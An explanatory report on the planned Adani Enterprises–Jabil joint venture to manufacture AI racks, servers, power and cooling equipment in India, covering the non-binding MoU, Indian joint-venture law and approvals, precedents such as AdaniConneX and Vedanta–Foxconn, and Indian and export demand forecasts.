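# The Adani Enterprises and Jabil plan to manufacture AI data centre equipment in India

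## What Adani Enterprises and Jabil announced

Adani Enterprises, the flagship company of India's Adani Group, and Jabil, a large US electronics manufacturer, plan to make AI data centre equipment in India through a joint venture they would own equally. On October 13, 2026, they said they had signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding (MoU), so either side can still withdraw. The joint venture does not exist yet and depends on definitive agreements (the binding contracts), approvals and customary conditions, according to *Adani Enterprises, Jabil plan to build mega AI, data centre infra platform* (2026), a report on the companies' statement by the Indian news agency IANS.

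Adani Enterprises and Jabil propose a manufacturing business that would build racks, servers, and power and cooling equipment for data centres and sell them to the companies that run those buildings. The phrase "infra platform" in that headline, like "multi-gigawatt AI infrastructure platform" in Odisha Diary's *Adani Enterprises, Jabil Sign MoU for 50:50 Data Centre Hardware Joint Venture* (2026), could easily be misread as meaning a chain of very large data centres. In the October statement, Gautam Adani, the group's chairman, described the step as a move from "powering and hosting AI infrastructure" to "engineering and manufacturing the critical systems".

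Adani is also planning data centres, which makes the confusion understandable. Adani Enterprises' *Adani Commits USD 100 Bn to Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) announced that programme in February, with a target of 5 gigawatts of data centres by 2035. The two companies mention the programme whenever they talk about the factory, and call the two plans aligned. But nothing in their June release or in press reports of the October statement allocates any of the $100 billion to the factory.

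### The two companies

Adani Enterprises is based in Ahmedabad, Gujarat, and its shares trade in Mumbai. It specialises in starting infrastructure businesses and then splitting them off as separate listed companies, as it did with Adani Ports, Adani Power and Adani Green Energy. In the company profile that accompanied the June release, Adani Enterprises (2026) listed its current ventures as green hydrogen, airports, data centres, roads, copper and petrochemicals, and did not mention server assembly. The company does have experience as an owner of data centres through AdaniConneX, a data centre developer that Adani Enterprises identified as one of its joint ventures in *Intimation for execution of Memorandum of Understanding (“MOU”) by AdaniConnex Private Limited* (2024).

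Jabil would bring the manufacturing experience. It is a contract manufacturer, a company that makes products for other companies to sell or use under their own names. Apple is its best-known customer. Jabil is based in St. Petersburg, Florida, has more than 100 sites worldwide and has been in business for about 60 years. Its revenue rose about 21%, from $29.8 billion in fiscal 2025 to $36 billion in fiscal 2026 (its fiscal year ends on August 31). It expects $44.5 billion in fiscal 2027, according to VCCircle's *Apple supplier Jabil, Adani sign pact for AI data centre equipment venture* (2026), which carries Reuters' report of the October signing.

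Evertiq's *Jabil and Adani plan 50:50 joint venture for AI hardware in India* (2026), which draws on Jabil's October press release, lists two recent Jabil acquisitions: Hanley Energy Group, which supplies power and energy management systems, and Mikros Technologies, which specialises in liquid cooling. Both are relevant to the Indian venture, which would make power and cooling equipment as well as computers.

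Jabil already has a plant in Pune, Maharashtra. In September 2024 it signed an MoU with the government of Tamil Nadu for a planned expansion in Tiruchirappalli, and in November 2024 it signed a non-binding one with the government of Gujarat to explore expansion there. The agreement with Adani is at least its third Indian MoU in a little over two years. It is a more serious proposition than the earlier two because it is with a business partner that would fund half of a company, rather than with a state government, although signing an MoU requires little of a company.

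### What changed between June and October

The October signing was the second announcement of the same plan. On June 15, 2026, the companies had announced that they intended to form a strategic alliance. Reuters' *Apple supplier Jabil, Adani partner to build AI data center infra platform* (2026) described this as a partnership, which made it sound more settled than it was. *Adani and Jabil plan to make AI data-centre gear in India* (Constantin, 2026) more carefully called it an intent, with no signed deal.

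| | June 15, 2026 | October 13, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Intent to form a strategic alliance | Signed but non-binding MoU |
| Ownership | No terms | Joint venture, 50:50 |
| Computing equipment | AI racks, servers, storage, networking | The same |
| Power and cooling equipment | Power and coolant distribution units, transformers, switchgear, bus bars, thermal systems | Power distribution units, liquid cooling systems, transformers |
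| Work at the customer's site | A general promise of "design-to-deployment" supply | Installation and commissioning |
| Rack manufacturing capacity | "Multi-GW" | Several gigawatts |
| Markets | India and export | India and export |
| Size of investment | No figure | No figure |

The first of three new details is that the companies would each own half of a joint company. In June they had not said that they would form one. With an equal split, neither partner can outvote the other.

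In October the companies signed a non-binding agreement that, according to VCCircle, outlines the framework for the venture. This is progress, though less than the June release might have led a reader to expect, because the companies said then that they were already working on "definitive operational frameworks and formal documentation". The June release also warned investors of the possibility of "not being able to satisfactorily negotiate and execute a binding agreement", and the October signing did not reduce that possibility.

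Evertiq reports that the venture would also provide installation and commissioning. Installation means putting the equipment in place at the customer's data centre and connecting it, and commissioning means testing it under working conditions before the customer takes it over. The venture would therefore need field engineers as well as a factory, and would be partly responsible if the equipment did not start on time.

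The shorter list of power and cooling equipment in October probably means little. The press reports omit switchgear and bus bars, but Evertiq gives its items as examples, and reporters shorten lists. The plan still covered the same computing equipment, at the same scale, for the same mix of Indian and foreign buyers.

### What the factory would make

The central product is the AI rack, a cabinet of AI processors, networking, power and cooling parts that works as one computing system. The rest of the range is either what goes inside such a rack or what keeps it running:

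- **Servers, storage and networking equipment.** Servers are the individual computers that slot into a rack. Storage holds the data, and networking equipment carries data between servers and between racks.
- **Power distribution units (PDUs).** They divide a data centre's electricity supply among racks, or within one.
- **Liquid cooling systems.** These include the coolant distribution unit (CDU), the set of pumps, heat exchanger and controls that circulates liquid through the racks and carries their heat away.
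- **Transformers, switchgear and bus bars.** Transformers change the voltage of the incoming supply. Switchgear connects and cuts off circuits, and bus bars are thick metal conductors that carry large currents over short distances.

In June the companies described all this as equipment for both the "white space" and the "grey space" of a data centre. White space is the hall where the racks stand, and grey space is the surrounding rooms that house the electrical and cooling plant. Making equipment for the two takes very different skills. A firm that is good at soldering circuit boards has no natural advantage in winding transformers, so such a broad list is ambitious. The companies argue that it would be convenient for buyers, who could get everything from one supplier.

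It is harder to tell how much of the work would happen in India. The June release names two processes. In surface-mount technology, machines place and solder components onto the surface of a bare circuit board. In box-build work, people and machines put finished boards, power supplies and cables into an enclosure. A plant that does both makes its own boards, while one that does only box-build work can import them. The phrase "manufacture and assemble" in the October reports fits either kind of plant, and the companies have not said what share of a rack's value they expect to add locally.

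The list does not include AI processors, the most expensive part of the rack. The venture would have to buy them, or build racks around processors that its customers buy and send.

The June release names three kinds of customers. The most important are hyperscalers, companies such as Google, Microsoft or Amazon that run very large cloud data centres. The others are co-location operators, who rent out space in their data centres to many tenants, and ordinary businesses with their own data centres. Mike Dastoor, Jabil's chief executive, said in October that the venture would let Jabil bring its rack-level products to "more hyperscalers in India and around the world".

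### What the companies have not disclosed

The June release does not give the factory's cost, location, opening date, customers or chip suppliers, all of which would help a reader judge whether it will be built. Reports by IANS, Evertiq and VCCircle on the October statement don't give these details either. News reports do leave things out, but a business reporter would be very unlikely to cut a site or a named customer, so the statement itself probably included neither.

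Reuters noted in June that the companies had disclosed no financial details. Across both announcements, the companies cite a world market of more than $3 trillion over seven years, Adani's $100 billion for data centres and Jabil's annual revenue, but none of these figures is an amount anyone has promised to spend on the factory.

Neither the June release nor the reports of the October announcement give a start date for construction or production. The customers are still identified only as "hyperscalers". The June release promised "thousands" of jobs, without a specific figure or location.

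Jabil can be much more specific once it has decided on a factory, a stage the Indian venture has not reached. On July 7, 2026, about three weeks after the June announcement, *Jabil to Open Manufacturing Facility in Marshall County* (2026), from the Mississippi governor's office, reported that Jabil would invest more than $119 million in a new plant for data centre equipment and create about 2,200 jobs. Jabil was buying and renovating an existing building of 1.5 million square feet for the plant. The comparison is a little unfair to the Indian plan, since in Mississippi Jabil needed no partner and had already found a building.

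### What "multi-gigawatt" means

The only figure the companies give for the factory is its rack manufacturing capacity, which VCCircle reports as "multi-gigawatt" and Evertiq as "several gigawatts". A gigawatt is a billion watts. The capacity is the total power that all the racks would draw when running, not the electricity that the factory would use. The industry measures capacity this way because electricity is what limits a data centre, so buyers think in megawatts and gigawatts before they think in racks.

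Turning gigawatts into racks takes one assumption, the power of a single rack. Take, as an illustration, a rack that draws 130 kilowatts. One gigawatt is 1,000,000 kilowatts, so:

1,000,000 ÷ 130 ≈ 7,700 racks per gigawatt

The smallest whole number "multi" could mean is two. Two gigawatts would be about 15,400 of these example racks, and three would be about 23,100.

The number of racks in a gigawatt depends heavily on how much power each rack draws. At 100 kilowatts each, a gigawatt is 10,000 racks, and at 200 kilowatts it is 5,000. A factory's capacity in gigawatts can therefore rise without the factory getting any bigger. A plant that makes 7,700 racks a year produces one gigawatt of them at 130 kilowatts each and two gigawatts at 260. If customers move to racks that draw more power, the venture could reach "multi-gigawatt" capacity with much less floor space than it would need with today's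 racks.

A larger uncertainty is the period the figure covers, which neither the June release nor the October reports give. Factory capacity is normally an annual rate, and makers of solar panels routinely quote gigawatts per year, so that would be the natural way to read the figure. In June the companies said they planned to "deploy" several gigawatts of rack manufacturing capacity. Evertiq reported that the capacity would "support" computing systems with a combined power of several gigawatts, which could equally well describe the factory's total output over several years.

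The plant must finish about 42 example racks a day, every day of the year, if two gigawatts is an annual figure, but about eight a day if it is the total for the first five years. Adani's own five-gigawatt data centre programme would need at most about 38,500 example racks, and fewer in practice, because cooling and other equipment use some of a data centre's power. A factory that makes two gigawatts a year could supply the whole programme in two and a half years and would then depend on other customers. At the slower rate, this would take twelve and a half years, so Adani's orders alone could keep the factory running past the programme's 2035 deadline.

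## Turning the memorandum into a company

By early December 2026, neither Adani Enterprises nor Jabil had announced a definitive agreement. They still have to complete the usual steps to form a joint company in India, most of which happen in private.

In June, two days after the first announcement, an analyst asked Jabil's Mike Dastoor whether the project would be a joint venture or whether the partner would fund it. Dastoor replied that the companies had not worked out structure or capital, according to the transcript in LSEG's *Q3 2026 Jabil Inc Earnings Call* (2026). The October memorandum settled the structure in outline, but not the capital.

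### What the memorandum commits the companies to

Indian law has no special category for memoranda of understanding, and a document's title doesn't decide whether it is binding. Courts ask whether the parties meant to bind themselves and whether the terms are definite enough to enforce. In *Speech and Software Technologies v Neos Interactive*, reported in 2009, the Supreme Court of India held that an agreement to enter into another agreement is not enforceable. But in *Kollipara Sriramulu v Aswathanarayana* (1968), the same court had held that parties can be bound even if they plan to sign a formal contract later.

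Adani Enterprises and Jabil called their memorandum non-binding and made the venture depend on later contracts. If Jabil withdrew before signing those contracts, Adani Enterprises would have almost no chance of forcing it to return or of recovering the profits it had hoped to make.

Memoranda of this kind usually contain a few binding clauses. A confidentiality clause lets each side show the other its costs and customer contracts. An exclusivity clause stops either side from negotiating the same project with a rival for a fixed period. Other clauses commonly set who pays the advisers, where the parties would settle a dispute and when the memorandum expires.

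Neither company has published the memorandum, and the press reports mention no binding clause or expiry date. An exclusivity clause would be the most informative term for an outsider, because without one Jabil is free to discuss the same factory with another Indian group, and Adani Enterprises is free to discuss it with another manufacturer. An expiry date would also matter, because a memorandum can lapse without an announcement.

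A non-binding memorandum can still lead quickly to a decision to build. Jabil signed one with the government of Gujarat in November 2024. About four months later it announced that it would open a factory in the state, its second in India, and said the decision came under that memorandum. Gujarat was an easier case, though, because Jabil was the only company that had to decide.

### The steps to a working company

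The order varies a little from deal to deal, but a joint venture like this one normally goes through six steps:

1. Due diligence, in which each company examines what the other would bring. Jabil would check the land title, power connection and permits at any site Adani offers. Adani Enterprises would want to know whether Jabil's customers would accept racks from an Indian plant.
2. A shareholders' agreement. This is the central contract. It fixes how much each partner invests, who sits on the board, which decisions need both partners and how a partner can leave.
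3. A technology licence, under which Jabil would let the venture use its designs, test software and production methods. The licence would have to cover sales abroad as well as in India, or the venture could not export.
4. Supply and service contracts. The venture might buy power and land from Adani companies, and parts and engineering from Jabil. Each partner would then be selling to a company it only half owns, which gives it a reason to overcharge. Contracts with Adani Enterprises would also count as related-party transactions, so its audit committee would have to approve them, and its shareholders the largest ones.
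5. Approvals and "customary conditions". The second phrase usually covers routine protections, such as a partner's right to withdraw if something seriously damages the project before closing.
6. Incorporation and first capital. The partners register a new company, or take shares in an existing one, and pay for their shares. Under the Companies Act 2013 a new company cannot start business or borrow until a director declares that the founding shareholders have paid.

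Partners often sign the main contracts at the same time. Adani Enterprises' *Intimation for signing of Share Purchase Agreement (“SPA”) and Shareholders Agreements* (2025) reported that the company signed both kinds of agreement on July 24, 2025, for a copper tube business with MetTube, a manufacturer with plants in Malaysia and India.

Incorporation is the easiest of the six steps and the weakest evidence that a factory will be built. AdaniConneX, the data centre venture, registered a subsidiary in February 2022 with capital of Rs 100,000, or about $1,300 at the time, according to Adani Enterprises' *Intimation for Incorporation of a Wholly Owned Subsidiary* (2022). A company called something like "Adani Jabil" could be registered in India with no more capital than that. The amount the partners pay for their shares would be far more informative.

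### Who would control a 50:50 company

The MetTube agreements are the best guide to what Adani Enterprises accepts in an equal manufacturing venture. Each partner may appoint the same number of directors and has an equal right to buy any new shares. Both must consent to changes in the capital structure or in where the business operates. If Jabil got similar terms, Adani Enterprises could not dilute Jabil's holding simply by investing more money, and neither partner could move the business into new territory without the other's consent.

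The share split does not by itself show who is in charge. Adani's technology venture with Sirius, a company from the United Arab Emirates, gave Adani 49% and Sirius 51%, yet Adani Enterprises disclosed that the two would participate equally on the board. Two equal owners can also agree that one of them will appoint the chief executive and run the plant. Jabil is the obvious candidate because it knows how to build racks, while Adani could reasonably ask to appoint the finance chief.

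The model articles attached to the Companies Act give the chair of the board a second vote when the directors are tied. Unless the partners replace that rule, whichever of them appoints the chair will win every tie, and their equality will have little practical effect.

#### Breaking a deadlock

Suppose Jabil wants to spend $50 million on a new production line and Adani Enterprises doesn't. If the partners have equal votes, the proposal fails. Shareholders' agreements usually refer such a dispute to the two chief executives, then perhaps to a mediator or, on a technical question, an independent expert. If the partners still can't agree, one may have to buy out the other.

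A well-known device for this is the "shotgun" clause. One partner names a price per share, and the other must either buy or sell at that price. This encourages a fair price, because the partner who names it doesn't know whether it will be buying or selling.

India's foreign exchange rules make this awkward. A foreign company that buys unlisted shares from an Indian resident must pay at least fair value, and an Indian resident that buys from a foreign company may pay at most fair value. Say that a valuer puts the shares at Rs 100 each:

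- At Rs 80, Adani Enterprises could buy Jabil's shares, but Jabil could not buy Adani's.
- At Rs 120, Jabil could buy Adani's shares, but Adani Enterprises could not buy Jabil's.

Only a price of exactly Rs 100 is allowed whichever partner is buying. The rules also forbid guaranteeing a foreign investor an exit price. A buyout clause between Adani Enterprises and Jabil would therefore probably have to rely on an independent valuation, which is slower and which the partners could dispute.

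#### Selling a stake

Partners commonly agree not to sell their shares for some years, and after that to offer them to each other first. They should put these restrictions in the company's articles as well as in their private agreement, because in *V.B. Rangaraj v V.B. Gopalakrishnan* (1992) the Supreme Court refused to enforce one that appeared only in a private agreement.

This clause matters particularly to Jabil because Adani Enterprises' business is to start companies and later split them off, so Jabil could end up with a different partner from the one it chose. Jabil would want the agreement to specify whether Adani Enterprises may transfer its half to another Adani company without asking Jabil.

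#### Designs and competition between the partners

Dastoor told analysts in June that Jabil avoids the risks of owning products and intellectual property, according to LSEG. Hyperscalers often own the designs of the racks they order, and Jabil builds to those designs. The venture could work the same way, with each customer licensing its design for a particular order.

Power and cooling equipment is harder. Jabil would presumably keep ownership of the designs it recently acquired with Hanley Energy Group and Mikros Technologies, and license them to the venture. The contracts would have to specify who owns improvements made by the venture's engineers, and whether the factory can keep using Jabil's methods if Jabil leaves. If it can't, Jabil could threaten to shut the plant by leaving.

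Jabil already has a networking and communications business in India, and networking equipment is also on the joint venture's product list. In the quarter that ended in May 2026, Jabil's networking and communications revenue rose by more than 50%, helped by growing production in India, and Dastoor said that Jabil's Indian revenue had almost doubled in a year. Jabil could transfer the Indian networking business to the venture, keep it and promise to serve different customers, or keep it and compete with the venture. Jabil will probably resist a transfer, because it would have to share the profits of a fast-growing operation with Adani.

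Exports raise the same problem, because Jabil also makes data centre equipment in the United States. When a foreign hyperscaler orders racks, someone has to decide whether to make them at a plant Jabil owns outright or at one it half owns.

The Indian Contract Act limits any non-compete clause between the partners, because it makes agreements in restraint of trade void, with narrow exceptions. In *Gujarat Bottling v Coca-Cola* (1995), the Supreme Court accepted a restriction that applied only while the contract was running. The partners could therefore probably enforce a promise not to compete during the venture, but probably not one that bound Jabil after it left.

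### The Indian approvals

None of the approvals needed to form the company looks like a serious obstacle, though one depends on how the partners structure the company.

The Competition Act 2002 requires companies to notify the Competition Commission of India of acquisitions and mergers above certain sizes. Government rules issued in 2024 exempt most deals in which the target has Indian assets of no more than Rs 450 crore (a crore is 10 million, so this is roughly $50 million) or Indian turnover of no more than Rs 1,250 crore. A new company has neither assets nor turnover, so it would normally be exempt. If Jabil put its existing Indian networking business into the venture, that business's assets and sales would count, and the partners might have to notify the Commission. After notification, the Commission has 30 days to form a first view and 150 days to finish its review.

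Meeting the foreign investment rules should be simpler still. India lets foreigners own up to 100% of a manufacturing company under the "automatic route", without asking the government first. Since April 2020 investors from countries that share a land border with India, including China, have faced stricter rules, but Jabil is American. After issuing shares to Jabil, the venture would have 30 days to report the investment to the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank.

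The stock exchange disclosure rule is the most useful of these rules to an outsider, though it requires a company only to report an agreement, not to get it approved. Regulation 30 of the listing rules of the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the market regulator, requires a listed company to disclose binding joint venture agreements outside its normal business. Since 2023, a company that is party to such an agreement has had 12 hours to disclose it.

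The type of filing can help show whether the companies have moved from a memorandum to a real agreement. Adani Enterprises sent the June announcement to the exchanges as *Submission of Media Release* (2026), a covering letter with a press release attached. The MetTube filing had a table of the parties, their rights to appoint directors and their rights over new shares. A similar table for Jabil would be strong evidence of a real agreement. The words "Regulation 30" alone would not be, because Adani Enterprises also used them in January 2024 for a memorandum that AdaniConneX had signed.

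Jabil's filings are a less reliable guide. US rules require a listed company to report a definitive agreement outside its ordinary business within four business days, but only if it is material. With $36 billion in annual revenue, Jabil could decide that its half of an Indian start-up is too small to report.

### AdaniConneX, which the partners built

Adani Enterprises has formed an equal venture with an American specialist before. On February 23, 2021, it signed a joint venture agreement with EdgeConneX, a data centre operator that then had 50 facilities around the world. According to Adani Enterprises' *Intimation under SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosure Requirements) Regulations, 2015* (2021), the partners used a subsidiary that Adani Enterprises had already formed to build a data centre in Chennai, and EdgeConneX was to receive half of it once the parties had met certain conditions.

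On the day they announced the venture, the companies introduced Jeyakumar Janakaraj as chief executive and said that development and construction had already begun in Chennai, Navi Mumbai, Noida, Vizag and Hyderabad.

By November 22, 2021, each partner owned half of AdaniConneX, and Adani Enterprises sold it another subsidiary, the one for Noida. The Chennai campus opened on November 4, 2022, a little over 20 months after the signing, according to Adani Enterprises' *AdaniConneX Announces the Opening of its Flagship Data Center Campus in Chennai* (2022). It started with 17 megawatts, less than 2% of the one gigawatt the partners had planned for the decade.

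The partnership has also lasted, which shows that equal ownership doesn't have to end in deadlock. Construction World's *Adani Enterprises Completes Rs 2.31 Bn Buy of Trade Castle Tech Park* reported that AdaniConneX was still a 50:50 company when it completed the purchase of a landholding firm it had agreed to buy in November 2025.

### Vedanta and Foxconn, which fell apart

The Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn competes directly with Jabil, and its first attempt to make chips in India went badly. In February 2022 it signed a memorandum with Vedanta, an Indian mining and metals group, to form a semiconductor company. Foxconn planned to pay $118.7 million for a 40% stake. In September 2022 the partners signed further memoranda with the state of Gujarat for chip and display plants costing about $19.5 billion.

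On July 10, 2023, 17 months after the first memorandum, Foxconn said it was leaving the project. A day later it said that the project had not moved fast enough and that the partners had been unable to overcome some difficult gaps. The partners had set up a company by then, but they never built the plants. Foxconn had to ask for its name to be removed from the company.

The partners mainly lacked technology. Neither had run the kind of chip plant they proposed, so they needed a licence from a third company. Reuters reported in 2023 that talks with the European chipmaker STMicroelectronics had stalled. The project also relied on the Indian government to pay half of its cost, but the government had not approved this.

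In June 2023 SEBI fined Vedanta's listed company Rs 3 million over a press release that made it look like Foxconn's partner, when the partner was its parent company. The Jabil plan has become clearer about who the Indian partner is. The opening of the plan's June release named the Adani Group, a loose term for many separate companies, while the October memorandum names Adani Enterprises.

### Which precedent fits better

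| | AdaniConneX | Vedanta and Foxconn | Adani Enterprises and Jabil |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public step | Joint venture agreement | Memorandum | Statement of intent, then memorandum |
| Ownership | 50:50 | 40% for Foxconn | 50:50 planned |
| Technology | EdgeConneX already ran data centres | Partners needed a licence from a third company | Jabil already builds AI racks |
| Site at first announcement | Five locations, work begun | None | None |
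| Result | First campus open after 20 months | Foxconn left after 17 months | No definitive agreement by early December 2026 |

The paperwork for the Jabil plan looks much more like that of Vedanta and Foxconn than that of AdaniConneX. The plan has a memorandum, a large ambition and no site. AdaniConneX already had a signed contract, a company and building work under way when it was first made public.

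In substance, the plan is closer to AdaniConneX. Dastoor said in June that Jabil had been making this kind of equipment for three or four years, so the venture would not need an outsider to teach it how. A rack factory can also start with one production line and add more, much as AdaniConneX started with 17 megawatts, whereas a chip plant needs most of its money before it sells anything. The plan therefore largely avoids the problem that did most to sink the Foxconn venture. Two cases are too few to support a firm forecast, but they suggest that if this plan fails, the cause will probably be customers, money or control rather than an inability to build racks.

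### The time left to sign

Dastoor said in June that the venture could realistically start making meaningful contributions in fiscal 2028, which ends on August 31, 2028. He estimated that a new facility would take 12 to 18 months to build out, when discussing a possible expansion in North Carolina. At that pace, the partners would have to start construction in India between the end of February and the end of August 2027 to finish by the end of fiscal 2028. That would leave no time for production within the fiscal year, so they would realistically need their main contracts by about the spring of 2027. They would have longer if they used an existing building.

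AdaniConneX's pace suggests a similar deadline. If Adani Enterprises and Jabil signed on January 1, 2027 and took as long as AdaniConneX did to open its first campus, the factory would open in September 2028, just after fiscal 2028 ended.

There was little sign in the autumn that the venture was moving quickly. On November 9, a month after the signing, Moneycontrol Hindi's *Adani Group* (2026) reported that Adani Enterprises planned to invest Rs 35,000–40,000 crore a year over the next two years. It listed the main priorities as airports, 1.2 gigawatts of data centres and a PVC plastics complex at Mundra, but not a rack factory. A first-stage factory may have been too small to list, and the company was unlikely to budget for a venture whose terms it had not agreed.

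## Finding buyers in India and abroad

If "multi-gigawatt" means two gigawatts of AI racks a year, India probably can't buy enough to keep the factory busy. Most forecasts put the whole country's needs at an average of about one gigawatt a year or less until 2030, and the venture would win only part of that. It would have to export most of what it made, largely to a few American cloud companies that already have rack makers elsewhere.

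### The forecast of 5 to 8 gigawatts

In June, Adani Enterprises (2026) cited "industry forecasts" that India's data centre capacity would reach 5–8 gigawatts by 2030, without naming a forecaster. The most likely source is the research firm Bernstein, which had used the same range days earlier. Asianet Newsable reported that Bernstein expected capacity to grow from 1.5 gigawatts to the higher end of the range because a capacity shortage in the Middle East was pushing demand towards India.

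Others had already published similar forecasts for India's data centre capacity. In November 2025, the investment bank Jefferies forecast 8 gigawatts by 2030, according to Republic World (2025). A report that an Indian minister launched in May 2026 gave a range of 4–8 gigawatts, according to IANS's *India’s data centre capacity likely to grow up to 8 GW*.

India's current data centre capacity is uncertain. An official factsheet put it at 1.57 gigawatts in August 2026, up from about 0.375 in 2020, according to IANS's *India's data centre capacity likely to touch 8 GW by 2030* (2026). Other recent counts range from 1.3 to about 2 gigawatts, partly because firms count different things. For example, the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield covers only the seven largest markets.

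Starting from Bernstein's 1.5 gigawatts in mid-2026 and reading "by 2030" as the end of that year, India has four and a half years to reach the forecast:

(5 − 1.5) ÷ 4.5 ≈ 0.8 gigawatts a year

(8 − 1.5) ÷ 4.5 ≈ 1.4 gigawatts a year

Other forecasts vary widely. The lowest recent estimate is about 2.8 gigawatts operating in mid-2030, according to Times of Oman's *India's data centre capacity may reach 3-3.6 GW by 2030* (2026). It comes from an expert assessment, cited in August by the Indian investment bank Axis Capital, which described the industry's public targets of 6–8 gigawatts as aggressive. Wood Mackenzie's *India data centre capacity to reach 12 GW by 2030* has the highest forecast. Forecasts from the consultancy KPMG, in *India data centre opportunity* (2026), and the rating agency Crisil, reported in IANS's *India’s data centre capacity set for 5-fold surge by 2030* (2026), fall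 in between.

| Forecaster | Starting capacity (GW) | Forecast (GW) | Average added each year (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axis Capital | 1.3–1.4 | 2.8 by mid-2030 | 0.4 |
| Bernstein | 1.5 | 5–8 by 2030 | 0.8–1.4 |
| KPMG | 1.9 | 7–7.5 by March 2030 | 1.3–1.4 |
| Crisil | About 1.5 | 7.5 by March 2030 | 1.5 |
| Wood Mackenzie | 2.2 | 12 by 2030 | 2.0 |

India is building far more slowly than most of these forecasts require. IANS's *India's likely to add 200 MW data centre capacity in H2* (2026) reports that the property firm CBRE counted about 130 megawatts of new capacity in the first half of 2026 and expected more than 200 in the second, or roughly 0.33 gigawatts for the year. India would have to build more than twice as fast to reach the bottom of Bernstein's range, and more than four times as fast to reach the top.

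Developers have planned for that kind of growth, but they have started building only a small part of it. Cushman & Wakefield expected another 3,860 megawatts by 2030, with 509 under construction and the rest still in planning, according to IANS's *India's data center capacity surges to 1,789 MW in Jan-June* (2026). The first phase of a project alone takes at least 32–36 months, according to the Axis Capital assessment, so a project that starts after about April 2028 will not finish its first phase by the end of 2030. Power approvals take around 18 months, and the leading makers of large backup generators have sold their output roughly two years ahead.

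The best counterevidence is Crisil's finding that customers have already signed long-term contracts, typically for 15–20 years, for nearly half of the 6 gigawatts of new capacity it expects. If developers built only that half, India would have about 4.5 gigawatts in total. The factory's planners could reasonably assume about 5 gigawatts in 2030, but should be wary of assuming 8.

### How much of the growth is AI racks

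Only part of a data centre's power reaches its computing equipment. The industry measures this with power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the building's total power divided by the power that reaches the equipment. KPMG gives a target of less than 1.3 for data centres designed for AI. At 1.3, a building that draws one gigawatt runs 0.77 gigawatts of computing equipment.

Whether this deduction is needed depends on whose figures are used. w.media's *India’s DC Industry capacity expected to touch 1.8 GW by 2027* (2025) shows that the property firm JLL counts "live IT load", the power of the computing equipment alone, so its figures need no adjustment. Bernstein and KPMG don't make clear what their figures include, so the calculations below give a range, with and without the deduction.

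The second adjustment excludes ordinary servers, which run websites, payment systems and company software. KPMG expects AI to add 3.5–3.9 gigawatts of Indian demand between fiscal 2026 and fiscal 2030, and other uses to add 1.7 gigawatts. AI's share averages 0.9–1.0 gigawatts a year over those four years, or about 0.7 after the PUE deduction.

Wood Mackenzie, which forecasts AI capacity separately, expects it to grow from 275 megawatts in 2025 to 6,546 megawatts in 2030. That is an average increase of 1.25 gigawatts a year, or just under 1 gigawatt after the deduction. Applying KPMG's split to the Axis Capital figures gives only about 0.2 gigawatts.

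Investors' commitments so far look less focused on AI than these forecasts suggest. According to CBRE, just over 15% of the money pledged to Indian data centres since 2021 was linked to AI demand. Some of those pledges predate the AI boom, and general cloud projects can end up housing AI, so AI's share will probably be higher over the next few years. But the 15% figure is still a reason to doubt KPMG's figures, which imply that two-thirds of new capacity will be for AI.

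The timing also favours the venture, which an average doesn't show. If the AI capacity in Wood Mackenzie's forecast grew by the same percentage every year, India would add about 1.6 gigawatts in 2029 and 3.1 in 2030. The Indian market would then exceed the output of a two-gigawatt factory just as the factory reached full production. Only this forecast of the five gives that result, and it requires India to install about twice its current data centre capacity in 2030 alone.

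Ordinary servers, which the venture also plans to make, could still be useful business. KPMG puts an ordinary rack at 8–12 kilowatts, so 1.7 gigawatts would take around 170,000 racks, several times the number of AI racks that India is likely to need. Making ordinary racks would keep assembly lines busy but add little toward a target measured in gigawatts, because each rack draws so little power.

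### Adani's own data centres

Adani's data centre programme is the obvious first market. If the group built its planned five gigawatts evenly over the nine years from 2027 to 2035, it would add about 0.56 gigawatts a year, or 0.43 gigawatts of computing equipment after the PUE deduction. Even if the venture supplied every rack, Adani's sites would use between a fifth and slightly more than a quarter of a two-gigawatt annual output.

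The real figure would be lower, because some of the equipment will not be for AI and the tenants will choose much of it. The programme is also at an earlier stage than Adani's description suggests. In February, Adani Enterprises wrote of AdaniConneX's "existing 2 GW national data centre", but six months later the official count for all of India was 1.57 gigawatts. The two gigawatts must include sites that were still planned or under construction. Wood Mackenzie more clearly describes AdaniConneX's 2.6 gigawatts as an announced development pipeline.

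The February announcement also shows that Adani was thinking about manufacturing before it named Jabil. Adani predicted that the $100 billion programme would "catalyse" another $150 billion of spending by 2035 in areas including server manufacturing, electrical equipment and cloud services. It also promised to co-invest in Indian factories for transformers, power electronics and industrial cooling. That promise did not cover AI racks, which are now the centre of the plan with Jabil.

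### How much the factory would have to export

If the venture won a quarter of the Indian AI rack market that KPMG forecasts, a very good result for a new supplier, it would sell about 0.2 gigawatts a year in India. A plant that made two gigawatts a year would then have to export the other 1.8, or 90% of its output. If two gigawatts is instead the total for the first five years, these sales would take up about half of it, and exports would be useful but not essential.

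Nearby countries could not absorb 1.8 gigawatts a year. KPMG expects data centre capacity to grow by 2030 from 1.5–2 gigawatts to 5–6 in South-East Asia, and from about one to 3–4 in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Together the two regions would add roughly 1.6 gigawatts a year, including capacity for ordinary servers and cooling. If Bernstein is right about the Middle East, some Gulf demand may also move to India, which would give the venture a domestic buyer in place of a foreign one.

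The venture would need to sell to the United States, or at least to the American companies that buy equipment for data centres worldwide. KPMG expects world data centre capacity to rise from 90–100 gigawatts in fiscal 2026 to 160–170 in fiscal 2030, or about 17.5 gigawatts a year. Exports of 1.8 gigawatts a year would therefore be around a tenth of the capacity added worldwide, and more than a tenth of the AI racks.

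Replacement orders would eventually add to demand as the stock of AI racks grows. Data centre buildings last for decades, but owners often replace servers after about five years. Capacity forecasts leave out this demand. India has few AI racks to replace before the early 2030s. The United States has many more, which is another reason for the venture to seek buyers abroad.

### The $3 trillion and $50 billion claims

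The companies estimate a world market of $3 trillion over seven years, or about $430 billion a year on average, but gave no breakdown or outside source. They attribute it to investment in AI computing, which is broad enough to include processors the venture won't make and perhaps buildings it won't construct.

Jabil's own sales are a better guide to what a contract manufacturer can earn from the boom. In June it expected about $13.6 billion of AI-related revenue in fiscal 2026, up from $9 billion a year earlier, according to LSEG. That is about 3% of $430 billion, even though Jabil has factories on several continents and three hyperscale customers. The $3 trillion figure shows that the market is huge but is of little use in sizing an Indian factory.

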